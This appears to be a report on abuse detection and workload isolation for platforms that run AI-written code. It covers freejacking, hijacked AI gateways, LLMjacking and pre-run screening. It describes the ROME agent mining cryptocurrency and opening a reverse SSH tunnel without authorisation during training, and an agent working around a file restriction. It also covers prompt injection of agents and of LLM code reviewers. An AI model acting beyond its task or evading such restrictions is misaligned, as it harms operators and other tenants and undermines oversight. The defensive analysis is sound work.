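# Detecting abuse and isolating workloads on platforms that run AI-generated code

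## How a platform runs code written by an AI model

A code-execution platform runs programs written by AI models and returns the output. A language model on its own only produces text, so to total a column of figures exactly, test a bug fix or draw a chart, it writes a short program that a computer then has to run. That computer usually belongs to someone other than the user. It runs programs for many customers at once, and nobody has checked them beforehand.

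### The life of a job

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation gives the example of a user asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the mean and standard deviation of the numbers one to ten. Claude first evaluates whether running code would help. If so, it produces a structured message containing a command, and Anthropic runs the command on its own servers and returns the result to Claude. A *job* is one such request to run code, from submission to result. Each job belongs to a *tenant*, which is a customer, account or training run that shares the platform with others.

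The job arrives at an interface, which on a large platform first checks who sent it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage on the platform where the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its models. A request specifies the software the job needs, its processor and memory limits, an idle time after which the platform may shut it down, and the network addresses it may contact. An authorisation service confirms that the caller has permission. A placement service then rules out machines that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware, samples a few of the rest at random and picks the least loaded of those. Services like these make up the *control plane*, the platform's own software that accepts, schedules, meters and stops jobs. DeepSeek keeps the machines that run model-written code on a separate network from the trusted servers that send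 the requests, and permits only one path between them.

If every machine is busy, the job waits in a queue. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a report on a model for machine-learning engineering, describes a central scheduler that records each job, tracks which workers are free, and sends the job to one with suitable processors. A *worker* is a slot of computing capacity that takes a job from a queue and runs it. The *host* is the physical or virtual machine underneath, and one host usually runs many jobs at once. On DSec, the control plane's load data is always slightly out of date, so software on each host checks the host's capacity and refuses the job if there is no room. The placement service then tries another host.

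The worker now starts a *sandbox*, the restricted environment in which the job's code runs. It may be a container, which shares the host's operating-system kernel, or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Both need files, including an operating system, libraries and often a whole code repository. The files in use on DSec during one week came to more than 130 terabytes, far more than a single host can store, so hosts fetch the parts they need from a common storage system. This storage system is a *shared service*, a system that many sandboxes can reach, in this case through their hosts. Package mirrors, caches and log stores are also shared services.

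Once the code is running, any network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called *egress*, and platforms differ in how much they allow. Claude's sandbox has no internet access. Sandboxes in Cloud Run, Google's hosting service, block egress by default, but a developer can allow it with one option, according to Google Cloud's guide *Code execution in Cloud Run*. DSec allows finer control, such as letting a training task download packages from the main Python index but not the JavaScript one.

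For the request about averages, the platform sends the model whatever the script printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is zero if the script succeeded. The model reads them and either answers the user or tries again. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a guide to a similar tool, describes a model rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works as a typical use. One question can therefore lead to several jobs.

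The platform often keeps a sandbox after the job ends, because later commands may depend on files that earlier ones created. OpenAI discards a sandbox after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic saves an idle one after about five minutes and can restore it for up to 30 days. On DSec the median container lasts 17.4 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

The platform also has to remove sandboxes that are no longer needed, and that step can fail without anyone noticing. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of the sandbox service that Amazon built for training models, reports that when a caller gave up on a request the control plane had already accepted, the sandbox started anyway and the caller's retry started another. At the peak of one stress test, there were at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than slots for agents to use them. The service now follows each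 accepted request to its end, even after the caller has gone.

### Three kinds of service

Interpreters built into AI products, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, are the least visible kind. The customer pays for answers, and the code is a means to them. Some customers may not realise that any code runs: with Anthropic's current web search tool, the model filters search results with a script before reading them, and the platform supplies the sandbox without the customer having asked for one. (OpenAI calls its sandboxes containers but describes them as virtual machines. Product names are a poor guide to how a service separates its users.)

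Other companies rent out the sandbox itself. A developer building an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands, supplies the model and pays the company to run its code. On Google's service, a single command creates a sandbox, runs a program in it and then deletes the sandbox. By default, the program cannot read the passwords and keys of the application that launched it. Developers who prefer to run their own service can start from *Agent Sandbox*, open-source software that does much the same on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. A customer of a rented service can have many users of its own. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, lists among its customers an app-building business with more than a million users, who presumably all appear to E2B as one account.

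The heaviest demand comes from clusters that run code during model training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. When the task is to fix software, every attempt needs its own sandbox. Sandman then runs the tests in a separate sandbox, because the model could have altered the first one. The tenants on these clusters are training runs, often from different teams inside one company.

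These kinds overlap. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model whose developers built their training system on E2B's software and created over 100,000 sandboxes during training and evaluation. Amazon's team instead started with a managed interpreter from Amazon's cloud business, which offered one size of sandbox and, by default, 1,000 sessions at a time. The team obtained higher limits on some calls, but when two sets of runs recycled their sessions at the same time, the calls to stop them reached about 117 a second and attempts timed out. The team then built its own service, and a later group of training runs needed up to 1,728 attempts in progress at once.

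All the public figures on scale come from operators, and they do not all measure the same thing. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports over 10,000 sandboxes running at once on the platform behind a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Let It Flow* (2025) puts the capacity of ROCK, a platform from a team at Alibaba, at tens of thousands of simultaneous environments. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives up to 10,000 at once for a model that operates phones and computers. Sandman peaked at 11,858 at once, and in an earlier two-week period it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. DeepSeek's figures are much higher for a single unit of about 160 machines, which has held about 380,000 sandboxes at once, serves some 3 million a day and has started more than 5,000 in a second.

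Among companies that rent out sandboxes, Modal runs millions a day and supports up to 50,000 at once for a single customer, according to its engineers Weld and Adams in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*. They add that reinforcement learning can require millions at once. E2B's count of all the sandboxes it has started passed one billion in June 2026 and two billion in October, and is now above three billion.

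### What differs from ordinary cloud hosting

Cloud companies ran strangers' programs long before language models could write any. But an ordinary hosting customer deploys a program that its own staff wrote or chose, leaves it running for weeks or months, and can explain what it is for. On a code-execution platform, a program may run seconds after the model writes it, without anyone reading it first. Such a program can do damage even if nobody intends harm. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that searched every file on the system for some text, starting from the top directory. The search reached a special kernel file, triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. A human programmer could easily have typed the same command, but a platform may run several million unread programs in a day.

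Demand also arrives in bursts. A training run needs a whole batch of sandboxes ready together, and the largest jobs on DSec request up to 32,000. On Amazon's cluster, two runs that happened to start together produced 132 requests in one second, against an average of 1.8. After the burst, most of the sandboxes sit nearly idle while the model generates its next command. Yan and colleagues found that this waiting took up 74 to 91 per cent of a sandbox's life in the runs they sampled, and about nine in ten DSec sandboxes use no more than 5 per cent of the processor capacity they requested. Operators therefore pack sandboxes tightly, with up to 3,200 containers on a machine at DeepSeek, so each job shares its machine with many others. Other parts of the system can then run short before processors do. At Amazon, the bottleneck was often the services that handle every new sandbox, such as those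 that approve requests and assign network addresses.

The last difference is harder to plan for, because the tenant may not know what its own model is running. *Let It Flow* describes the clearest case. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the research team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed a misconfigured network rule or an intruder, so an operator who asked them about it that morning would have received a sincere but wrong answer. They then matched the firewall's timestamps against their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which their own model was calling tools and executing code. The model had used graphics processors for mining and had opened a connection to an outside address through which someone could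 have controlled the machine remotely, although none of its tasks had asked for either.

### Compromise and degradation

A job can harm a platform through *compromise* or *degradation*, and operators need different defences against each. Compromise means gaining unauthorised access to another tenant's files, the host, the control plane or a network. Degradation means making the service slower or unavailable for others.

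A script can degrade a platform without compromising anything. For example, a script that prints the letter "y" without end touches nothing outside its sandbox, but the platform saves all output, so the log store fills up and other tenants' jobs begin to fail because they have nowhere to write. A compromise can also happen without affecting performance. If a neighbouring sandbox on the same host doesn't require a password, a script can send it a short request and copy a file from it in a few milliseconds. No other job runs any slower, so no measure of speed or load would reveal the compromise.

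Both have close counterparts in practice. An agent on DSec ran a standard command that prints "y" forever, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of the output. At Amazon, an evaluation that sent requests without pacing them disrupted sandbox creation for the team's own work and for other jobs on the cluster. As for compromise, Yan and colleagues tested their own cluster and found that an unrelated container could run commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic they had blocked, because nothing checked incoming traffic. Someone with that access to a grading sandbox could have changed the score, and therefore what the model learned. Sandman now requires a different secret token for each sandbox on every call except health checks.

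Degradation is usually noticed because queues grow and people complain, but compromise can be detected only from a record of who reached what. Sandman does not log the requests its sandboxes receive, so Yan and colleagues list past use among the things their controls on incoming calls do not cover.

One event can involve both harms. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, an agent looking for answers to its task tried to get around the restriction with a low-level operation that swaps the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the filesystem and forced it to shut down. An operator watching only for service interruptions might well have blamed the shutdown on a faulty disk.

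## Deciding what counts as abuse

An operator who finds one job using every processor on a host can stop it within seconds. The next step depends on the cause. If the customer signed up to steal computing time, the operator should close the account. If someone has broken into an honest customer's account, closing it punishes the victim and leaves the intruder with whatever passwords the account contained. The customer's own model may also have started the job without being asked. Or the code may contain an infinite loop, in which case a short error message is enough.

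The table sorts abuse by these causes. The last row isn't abuse in the ordinary sense, but operators must be able to recognise it because it can do as much damage as an attack.

| Cause | Mainly at risk | Typical traces | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Free allowances, processor time, unpaid bills | Many new accounts running near-identical jobs | Suspend the linked accounts together and keep the sign-up and payment records |
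| Hijacked account or agent | The customer's money, passwords and data | A sudden change from the customer's usual activity; a familiar application starting unfamiliar programs | Stop the job, block its egress, revoke exposed keys and contact the customer through a channel the intruder does not control |
| Model acting beyond its task | Internal networks, training hardware, the tenant's results | Actions the task did not call for, at the same times as the model's own commands | Pause the run, block its egress, save the model's logs and alert the team that owns it |
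| Plain error | Processors, log storage, shared services | One operation repeating, with no new destination or purpose | Stop or slow the job and return a clear error message |

These traces overlap, and an operator often has to act before the cause is clear. The operator can *quarantine* a suspect job or tenant by moving it to separate, more restricted capacity without yet ending it. This limits the damage and preserves the evidence, and the operator can reverse it if the customer turns out to be honest.

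### Freejacking

*Freejacking* is mining cryptocurrency with free or trial computing allowances, often through many accounts. Mining means running repetitive calculations to earn coins from a cryptocurrency's network. On ordinary processors, the coins are usually worth far less than the computing time, so mining is profitable mainly when someone else pays for the computing.

The best-documented campaign became public in October 2022, when *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) described an operation that the security company Sysdig had named PURPLEURCHIN. It mainly targeted services that build and test software. A developer uploads code with a file of instructions, and the service carries out the instructions on its own machines. Like code-execution platforms, these services run strangers' programs, and several gave away computing time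 to attract customers. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gave each free account 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours.

The operation automated nearly every step. One program registered accounts by controlling a real web browser. It sent its traffic through servers in different countries so that the sign-ups did not share an address, and it got past the CAPTCHAs. A mail server collected the confirmation messages. Another program created a project in each GitHub account, and a third went through the accounts and started mining from each one. A single run could launch more than 30 copies of the miner. The copies connected to the operation's own relay server, so a firewall with a list of public mining services would not have recognised the traffic. Each project was used for only a day or two.

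Sources differ on the number of GitHub accounts. SoS-VO's *Massive Cryptomining Campaign Abuses Free-Tier Cloud Dev Resources*, a news summary, gives 300. Sysdig's original text gives "more than 30" and lists about 40 usernames, so the smaller figure is the one to use for Sysdig's findings. Sysdig also found 2,000 accounts on Heroku, which runs web applications, and 900 on Buddy, another build service.

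These counts were soon out of date. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's data and named the group behind it Automated Libra. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, last updated in January 2023, puts the total at more than 130,000 accounts, of which 100,723 were on Heroku, and traces the group's activity back to August 2019. At its peak in November 2022, the month after Sysdig exposed the operation, the group was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute. It can't have kept that up for long, because creating all the accounts outside Heroku would have taken only about a week at that rate.

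The providers bore most of the cost. Morin estimated it at $15 a month for each free GitHub account and $7 to $10 for accounts elsewhere. Earning $137 would have taken several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing time, or roughly $750 for every dollar earned. The estimate uses the price GitHub charged paying customers, so GitHub's actual cost was presumably lower, but almost certainly still far more than $137. Morin adds that honest customers may also face higher prices and slower service.

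Some of the cost was unpaid bills. Unit 42 found accounts that the group had probably opened with false or stolen card details, used for paid services and then abandoned. One of the largest debts Unit 42 found was $190, but it suspected that others were much larger. Requiring a payment card therefore adds a step but does not stop this kind of customer.

Definitions of abuse based on consumption don't fit PURPLEURCHIN well. An account could be part of the scheme without exceeding its free allowance, because the excess came from the number of accounts. The scheme also involved no break-in, as Morin points out. Without a rule about who may hold several accounts and what they may run, an operator looking at one of these accounts would have seen a new customer using all of a free trial.

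### Hijacked accounts and agents

Many 2026 reports of mining on AI systems concern attackers who took over someone else's system rather than opening their own accounts. On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace noticed mining traffic from a customer's *AI gateway*, a server that passes an organisation's requests to AI models and controls access to them. Arribas Lopez (2026) reconstructs the incident in *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface*. The server accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet and had received a great many from outside addresses. It then downloaded a 3.4-megabyte file from an address that appeared to host mining software. Minutes later, it began contacting a mining service over the encrypted protocol that ordinary websites use.

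Darktrace could not confirm how the intruder got in because the available records did not show whether any login had succeeded. The next day, a different user identity in the customer's cloud account tried to call AI models and create a new user. That looked like stolen credentials, but Darktrace could not connect it to the miner. An operator in this position knows that mining is under way and that someone may also have the customer's credentials, a problem that deleting the miner would not fix.

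The theft of credentials is better documented in three break-ins on AI systems that Microsoft (2026) investigated. On one gateway, the attackers copied the keys to AI model providers, installed a miner, removed rival miners' scheduled tasks and later extracted more keys from the gateway's database. Other attackers took over Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows, and used a workflow to open a command shell. From there they read the settings of neighbouring containers, which can include passwords, and started a miner. In the third case, on the document-search system RAGFlow, Microsoft saw no miner. The attackers had altered the application to send them each new model key a customer entered. An operator who looked only for heavy processor use would have caught the two mining cases and missed this one. A web application that suddenly opens a command shell or rewrites its own files is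 a better sign of hijacking than a busy processor.

Attackers also steal the use of AI models, which security researchers call *LLMjacking*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills. Sysdig points out that an exposed model server run by the victim imposes no quota and produces no invoice, so the victim may not notice the theft. Exploitation attempts start within hours of an exposed system appearing in internet scan results, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

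Attackers can also use a stolen model to carry out their attacks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up in the summer of 2026 to resemble an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool sent it their complete instructions, which were to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. A day later, a request came from a different address to decode a command that turned out to be a script for installing a miner. Symantec captured both requests but ran neither, so they are evidence of what attackers try to do, but not of how often it works or how much anyone earns.

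Attackers can also hijack an agent without stealing an account, by planting text that the model will take for instructions (*prompt injection*). The security company Wiz recorded such attempts, along with mining and credential theft, on decoys that it ran for 90 days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). On a code-execution platform, a web page that the agent read earlier can then determine what code it runs. Checks on the account would find nothing wrong, because the customer is genuine, the login is normal and the card is valid. Changing the customer's password would not help either, so the operator has to stop the agent and find the planted text.

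### The ROME incident

The mining on Alibaba's training servers, described earlier, is the best-known case of a model acting beyond its task. The model was a coding agent called ROME. Firewall violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs before its developers matched their timestamps with the training records. The developers then found in the model's logs that ROME had started the steps that produced the traffic.

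The most serious of these steps was the outside connection it opened, a *reverse SSH tunnel*. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. Normally the person outside makes the connection, and a firewall can refuse it. In a reverse tunnel, the computer inside connects outwards, and someone at the other end can then send commands back along the same connection, so a firewall that checks only incoming connections won't block it. The mining diverted computing power from training and made training more expensive.

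*Let It Flow* makes a good case that the model's own actions caused the traffic. Two separate sets of records agree, and the pattern held over several runs. Neither tunneling nor mining was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

The account also omits the number of episodes, their duration, the amount of computing time diverted and the commands used. The developers trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, so the unauthorised episodes could have been a handful or several thousand. They analysed the logs statistically, but the account gives only the resulting categories, not the figures. Nobody outside the team can work out from this how likely the same thing is on another platform.

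The developers conclude that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning. They may well be right, but although they ruled out the prompts, a file in a code repository or a downloaded package could have contained planted instructions. The account doesn't discuss that possibility, although the team later put malicious files into training tasks to teach the model to resist them. If there was such a file, ROME belongs with the hijacked agents. According to the paper, the platform restricts each sandbox's egress, but the developers don't explain whether the network rules were absent, wrong or circumvented during these episodes. Other cases raise the same question. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* notes that in the incidents in July and August 2026 in which AI developers' models reached other organisations' systems, some models defeated a control and others found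 none in place.

Press coverage in March 2026 supplied a story in place of some missing details. Axios described the incident as an escape in its headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The developers' account of the incident contains no such finding. An operator can classify the case without establishing a motive, by asking whether the task called for the action and whether anyone had authorised it.

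The operator needs the tenant's cooperation in a case like this, because only the tenant has the model's logs. An operator who immediately closes the account may lose the only record that can explain the traffic. Letting the run continue unchanged is no better, since the behaviour came back at Alibaba. A sensible operator would pause the run, cut its outside connections and return the account to normal once the team has identified the episodes.

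### Plain errors

The agents on DeepSeek's platform that endlessly printed "y" and crashed a kernel with an over-broad search did so by mistake. Errors like these usually repeat one operation, and the agent doesn't try to hide what it is doing. But an error can resemble an attack, for example when a faulty script requests the same web page thousands of times a second.

After stopping such a job, the operator should explain why. A model that receives only a failure notice may submit the same code again, but it can correct the code if told that it exceeded 60 seconds of processor time. A miner receives the same explanation and can adjust to stay just under the limit. This hardly matters for a published limit, which the miner could have looked up, but the message should leave out the signs that the operator uses to recognise mining, because miners could use them to avoid detection.

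### Hard cases

Suppose four jobs each keep eight processor cores fully busy for six hours. One mines cryptocurrency, one tries passwords on a locked file, one simulates the movement of a protein, and one is stuck in a loop. All four would produce the same flat line on a graph of processor use.

Network traffic helps somewhat in telling a miner from a simulation, because a miner has to fetch work and send back results, while a simulation can usually run without a connection. But some simulations send their progress to a colleague's server every few minutes, and a miner's traffic can be hard to recognize. PURPLEURCHIN's miners contacted a private relay, and the miner that Darktrace found used ordinary encrypted web traffic. The operator still needs to know what the customer is doing, who else it affects and whether those people have agreed.

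**Password recovery.** A student on a security course may have to recover the passwords in a scrambled list. Someone else may ask an AI assistant to open an old archive whose password they have forgotten, and the model writes a program that tries one candidate after another. A thief would use the same program, so the legitimacy of the job depends on who owns the file. Some operators avoid judging ownership by banning the activity. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab, a service for running code in a browser, and marimo's *molab restrictions on use*, for a similar service, both list password cracking as forbidden. Such a ban is easy to enforce, but it turns the student away. A more permissive operator could allow customers' own files and declared course exercises, under the usual limits on processor time, and refuse lists of other people's logins. The customer with the archive may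 not know which method the model chose, so refusing the job with an explanation is fairer than suspending the account.

A customer who pays for eight cores and runs a scientific simulation on all of them for a week has done nothing wrong. If the neighbours' jobs slow down, the operator has sold more capacity than the host can deliver or has failed to cap the job properly. The answer changes if a researcher without funds splits the simulation across 20 free accounts. The purpose is still respectable, but the cryptomining campaign PURPLEURCHIN used the same method on a larger scale, and Google's list of disallowed activities on Colab includes using multiple accounts to get around limits. The operator could reasonably merge the researcher's accounts and offer a paid plan or a research allowance, which would make no sense for a miner.

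Companies hire testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers scan networks and try to break in just as intruders do, often with the same programs. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who hijacked exposed AI servers between March and May 2026 to power their tools, two of which were frameworks for automated security testing. Only permission separates a security test from an attack, and a platform can't tell from the traffic whether permission was given.

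An operator cannot rely on a prompt writer's claim that a job is legitimate. The attackers who contacted Symantec's decoy had included a passage presenting the reading of passwords and keys as normal development work. A platform that allows security tests needs confirmation from the target's owner, obtained separately from the job, that lists the addresses, the dates and a person to call. The owner can consent only to attacks on their own system, so a test that would probe the sandbox or the platform's internal network needs the operator's permission.

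Before a product launch, a shop may run a load test, in which an agent sends its website as much traffic as 50,000 simultaneous visitors would, to check that the site can handle it. At the website, this traffic is indistinguishable from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with requests to make it unavailable. The shop can consent to the test for its own website but not for the other tenants, who share the platform's outbound network connection. An operator can allow the test at an agreed time and up to an agreed rate. Without an agreement, slowing the traffic is a better first step than closing the account, because it protects the target and the other tenants while someone phones the customer.

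### What a written rule must specify

An operator can't determine intent from use alone, so an acceptable-use rule has to refer to things the operator can check. The simplest approach is to forbid specific activities, whatever the reason for them. For example, GitHub's terms for Actions, its service for running automated jobs, prohibit cryptomining even on machines the customer supplies. Under such a rule, the operator only has to establish that a job is mining.

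Named prohibitions cannot cover everything, so operators add general clauses, which can leave users unsure what is allowed. GitHub also forbids any activity whose burden on its servers is "disproportionate to the benefits provided to users". In the forum question *Does use a GitHub action to update an article*, someone who wanted to rebuild a website every night to publish new articles worried that this would break the terms. The job is modest and the person seems honest, and a numerical limit, such as a monthly allowance of minutes, would have settled the question. Such limits are harder to promise on a free service, and Google warns Colab users that usage limits sometimes fluctuate. An operator could still publish its current limits and state that exceeding one will pause a job but will not count as misconduct.

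When an activity is acceptable only with someone's agreement, the rule should state whose agreement the customer needs, what proof the operator will accept and how far in advance to provide it. GitHub bans unauthorised access but exempts its own bug bounty programme, which at least identifies one group of testers clearly. A code-execution platform would need similar wording for tests on outside systems, plus a maximum rate for load tests.

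The rule must also define the customer. PURPLEURCHIN shows why limits should apply to a person or organisation rather than to each account, and why the operator should reserve the right to treat linked accounts as one. The opposite problem arises when many people share one account, as when a company builds its product on a rented sandbox service. If one of the company's users starts mining, suspending the account cuts off all the others. Marimo's terms partly address this by forbidding customers to resell computing power. A service that exists to supply other businesses can't do that, but it can require them to label each job with a stable identifier for the user who submitted it, so that it can block that user alone.

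Code written by a model needs its own clause. The tenant has to be responsible for stopping its agent and preserving the logs, because nobody else can do either. But the tenant should not automatically face the same penalty as someone who mined cryptocurrency on purpose, because that would give a team in the position of ROME's developers a reason not to report what it had found.

Finally, customers need to know what the operator may do and how to object. Marimo may ban accounts without notice, and its list of abuses includes creating "subjectively problematic" media, so an honest user has little chance of predicting a ban. Colab took a milder approach in 2022, after Google restricted software for making deepfakes. The Paypers' *Google banks AI systems used to generate deepfakes on Colab* reports that people who tried to run one such program saw a message that their code might be disallowed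 and that they could lose access in future. Such a warning suits activities that an honest customer might try without knowing the rule. It would be useless against PURPLEURCHIN, whose operators could replace an account in under a minute, and dangerous with a hijacked account, where the intruder might read it instead of the owner.

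## Screening accounts and code before a job runs

An operator can block some abuse before any code runs by screening customers when they sign up and jobs when they arrive. Every check also turns away some honest people, so the operator has to weigh the abuse prevented against the customers lost.

### Sign-up and payment checks

The simplest check is a confirmation email, but it stops only careless attackers. The mining campaign PURPLEURCHIN collected these emails automatically. Operators therefore add checks that are harder to pass. *Identity verification*, from the software storage and build service GitLab, requires every new user to confirm an email address and medium-risk users to confirm a phone number too. High-risk users may also have to supply a credit card. GitLab's *Identity verification development* adds that the service rejects internet phone numbers, which are easy to obtain in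 bulk, and makes users wait an hour after ten failed attempts.

Phone checks exclude honest people in some countries. GitLab lists 15 countries and territories where it cannot check phone numbers, including China, Indonesia and Pakistan, and 21 more where the check may fail. Users there can try a credit card, but those without one have to contact support and wait.

A card check normally shows only that the card is valid. Some hosts also take a payment. Leafcloud, a cloud company, explains in *Why charge a deposit on a free cloud trial?* that it takes a deposit because people used its trial to mine cryptocurrency. A real charge also gives the owner of a stolen card a chance to notice it, although perhaps not before the thief has used the account. CloudBees, which runs software-building jobs, suspended all free jobs after miners used up its free minutes. It planned to restore them for users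 who added a payment method or contacted its staff, and it acknowledged that asking for a card would put some people off. In the GitLab forum thread *CI/CD pipelines blocked*, a user's jobs stayed blocked even after they linked a card, and the profile page offered no way to verify the account.

Other providers accept more risk to attract customers. E2B gives new users $100 in credit and, according to its *pricing* page, requires no credit card. They can run 20 sandboxes at once for up to an hour each, with internet access by default. A dishonest customer with a hundred accounts can waste about $10,000 of computing. Vercel, a web-hosting company that also offers sandboxes, limits its loss on each free account with a quota. Once a customer exceeds it, Vercel stops creating sandboxes for that account until 30 days after the first use, and it never bills for the excess.

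### Links between accounts

Limits on each account do little against freejacking, so the operator has to work out which accounts belong to the same user. GitLab refuses a phone number or card already linked to a banned user. This makes it more expensive to return after a ban, but it doesn't stop anyone until GitLab has banned one of their accounts.

The submitted files can reveal a link between accounts earlier. Aqua Security's *The New Octocat Coin* describes a miner who ran several GitHub accounts with copies of the same projects, probably to attract less attention to each account and to have spares if GitHub banned some. An operator can compute a short fingerprint of each project and look for accounts that share one. A small edit changes an exact fingerprint, so the comparison also has to find near-copies. Honest users can submit near-copies too. For example, 30 students on a programming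 course may submit almost the same project from the same university on the same afternoon. A link therefore justifies reviewing the accounts together or giving them one shared allowance, but not banning them all.

Network addresses are weaker evidence. Railway, a hosting company, lets anyone start a small virtual machine without an account. Railway's *Free Plan* limits each address to three machines a day. PURPLEURCHIN sent its sign-ups through servers in several countries, so under this limit each new address would have given it three more machines. A class sharing one university address could start only three machines a day in total. Railway also caps the number of free machines running at once in each region, which limits its total loss however many addresses an attacker controls. When a region is full, honest visitors have to wait or sign up.

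### Trust levels

An operator knows little about a new account, so many platforms set its limits low and raise them later. The table shows one of the clearest published examples, from Daytona, which rents out sandboxes. It combines the requirements in Daytona's *Limits* with the rules in its *Network Limits (Firewall)*. The processor figures are totals for all of a customer's running sandboxes.

| Tier | Requirement | Virtual processors | Internet access |
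|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified email address | 10 | Restricted |
| 2 | Linked credit card and a $25 payment | 100 | Restricted |
| 3 | $500 payment | 250 | Full by default |
| 4 | $2,000 payment every 30 days | 500 | Full by default |

Customers on the two lower tiers cannot lift the network restriction themselves. This strictness is sensible because miners need to reach a mining service and attackers need to reach the systems they target. However, it also blocks honest new customers whose agents need to contact an unlisted website.

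These tiers are based on payment rather than good behaviour. A customer can move up to Tier 4 immediately, according to Daytona's *How to upgrade your account tier and rate limits*. In August 2025, Daytona also required a linked GitHub account for Tier 2 and a verified business email and phone number for Tier 3, but its current list includes none of these. Prepayment protects the company from unpaid bills and makes mining pointless for anyone spending their own money. It offers much less protection against a stolen card, and none against an intruder who takes over an account already on Tier 4.

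Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies more on an account's history. It gives new accounts reduced quotas, including for its microVMs, and raises them automatically as usage grows, according to its *Lambda quotas*. Raising quotas gradually gives an operator time to notice abuse while the account is still small, but it penalises businesses that open many accounts for good reasons. In the forum question *What can I do about lambda concurrency being set to 10*, a business owner with a separate account for each customer complained that new accounts allowed only 10 simultaneous runs instead of the usual 1,000. The owner said that setting up a customer had taken 20 minutes and might now take days.

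A new user can connect a GitHub account to Railway, which considers the account's age and activity, among other things, before granting full network access. This makes new GitHub accounts less useful to an attacker, although aged or stolen ones would still work. The decision is automatic, and Railway does not respond to requests for verification. One user, samdc73, wrote in *Limited Trial?* that they received the restricted trial even though their GitHub account was fairly active and not new. Staff replied that they could not re-evaluate the decision but that a paid plan would remove the restriction. Another user, ledesignst, learned in *Trial not a trial?* that they would have to pay before trying the service, and left. Two complaints are too few to establish how often this happens, and Railway can't easily find out without an appeal process.

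### Images and dependencies

A job includes software written by other people. Its sandbox starts from an *image*, a stored set of files that usually includes an operating system and libraries, and the code may need other packages, called *dependencies*. A scanner can compare all these files with lists of known malicious programs.

Many scanners look instead for known vulnerabilities, flaws that an outsider could exploit. Such a scan helps the tenant, but it is weak evidence of the tenant's honesty, because a mining program can be free of known flaws. Lists of malicious software are more useful for detecting abuse. Aqua Security found that the miner with several GitHub accounts also installed a package called node-process-hider from npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, to conceal the mining program. A scanner with that name on its list would have flagged the job, but it would have missed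 a copy under a new name until somebody reported it.

Screening affects honest users mainly through delays and false alarms. An operator can avoid most of the delay by scanning each image once and reusing the result for every sandbox that starts from the same files. This does not cover packages that a job downloads after it starts, unless the platform makes the job use a mirror of packages it has already scanned. False alarms are harder to avoid for security testers, whose images contain many of the programs that intruders use.

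### Reading the submitted code

The platform can also inspect the code without running it (*static inspection*). The simplest method is a rule that searches for a pattern, such as the name of a mining program or the address of a mining service. A rule runs in milliseconds, always gives the same result for the same code, and is easy to explain to a customer who objects. But it is also easy to evade, because a program can store the address in two halves and join them when it runs. The rule would also flag a harmless lesson on mining that mentions the address.

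A *classifier*, a program trained on examples of malicious and harmless code, scores each new piece of code. It can recognise variations that no rule describes, but it is less reliable on code unlike its examples, and a score such as 0.87 doesn't show an honest customer what to correct. A language-model reviewer can explain what the code appears to do. If the platform also has the user's request, the reviewer can compare the code with it and detect mismatches, such as a program for drawing a chart that opens a connection to an unknown server. That makes it the most promising of these methods for catching agents that act beyond their task. But it is slower and costs more as the code gets longer, and an attacker can plant a comment in the code that instructs the reviewer to approve it.

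These methods also work in combination. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that detects malicious packages by representing their code as a graph, extracting the most relevant part and passing it to a language model. On large packages, this often shortened the model's input by a factor of ten or more. Extracting the relevant part took 10 to 11 seconds per package on one collection, which is acceptable for a package scanned once but far too slow for a script that runs for half a second.

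The same work also tested ChatGPT 3.5 without the graph. It found 28 per cent of the malicious packages in one collection and 73 per cent in another. In the first, nearly two thirds of the packages it flagged were harmless. The model is several generations old, so current reviewers should do much better, but the gap between the two collections suggests that a reviewer should not be chosen from a single test. Even a small error rate can affect many jobs on a large platform. One group of DeepSeek's machines serves roughly 3 million sandboxes a day. If each ran one job and a reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless job in a thousand, about 3,000 harmless jobs a day would stop or wait for a person to look at them.

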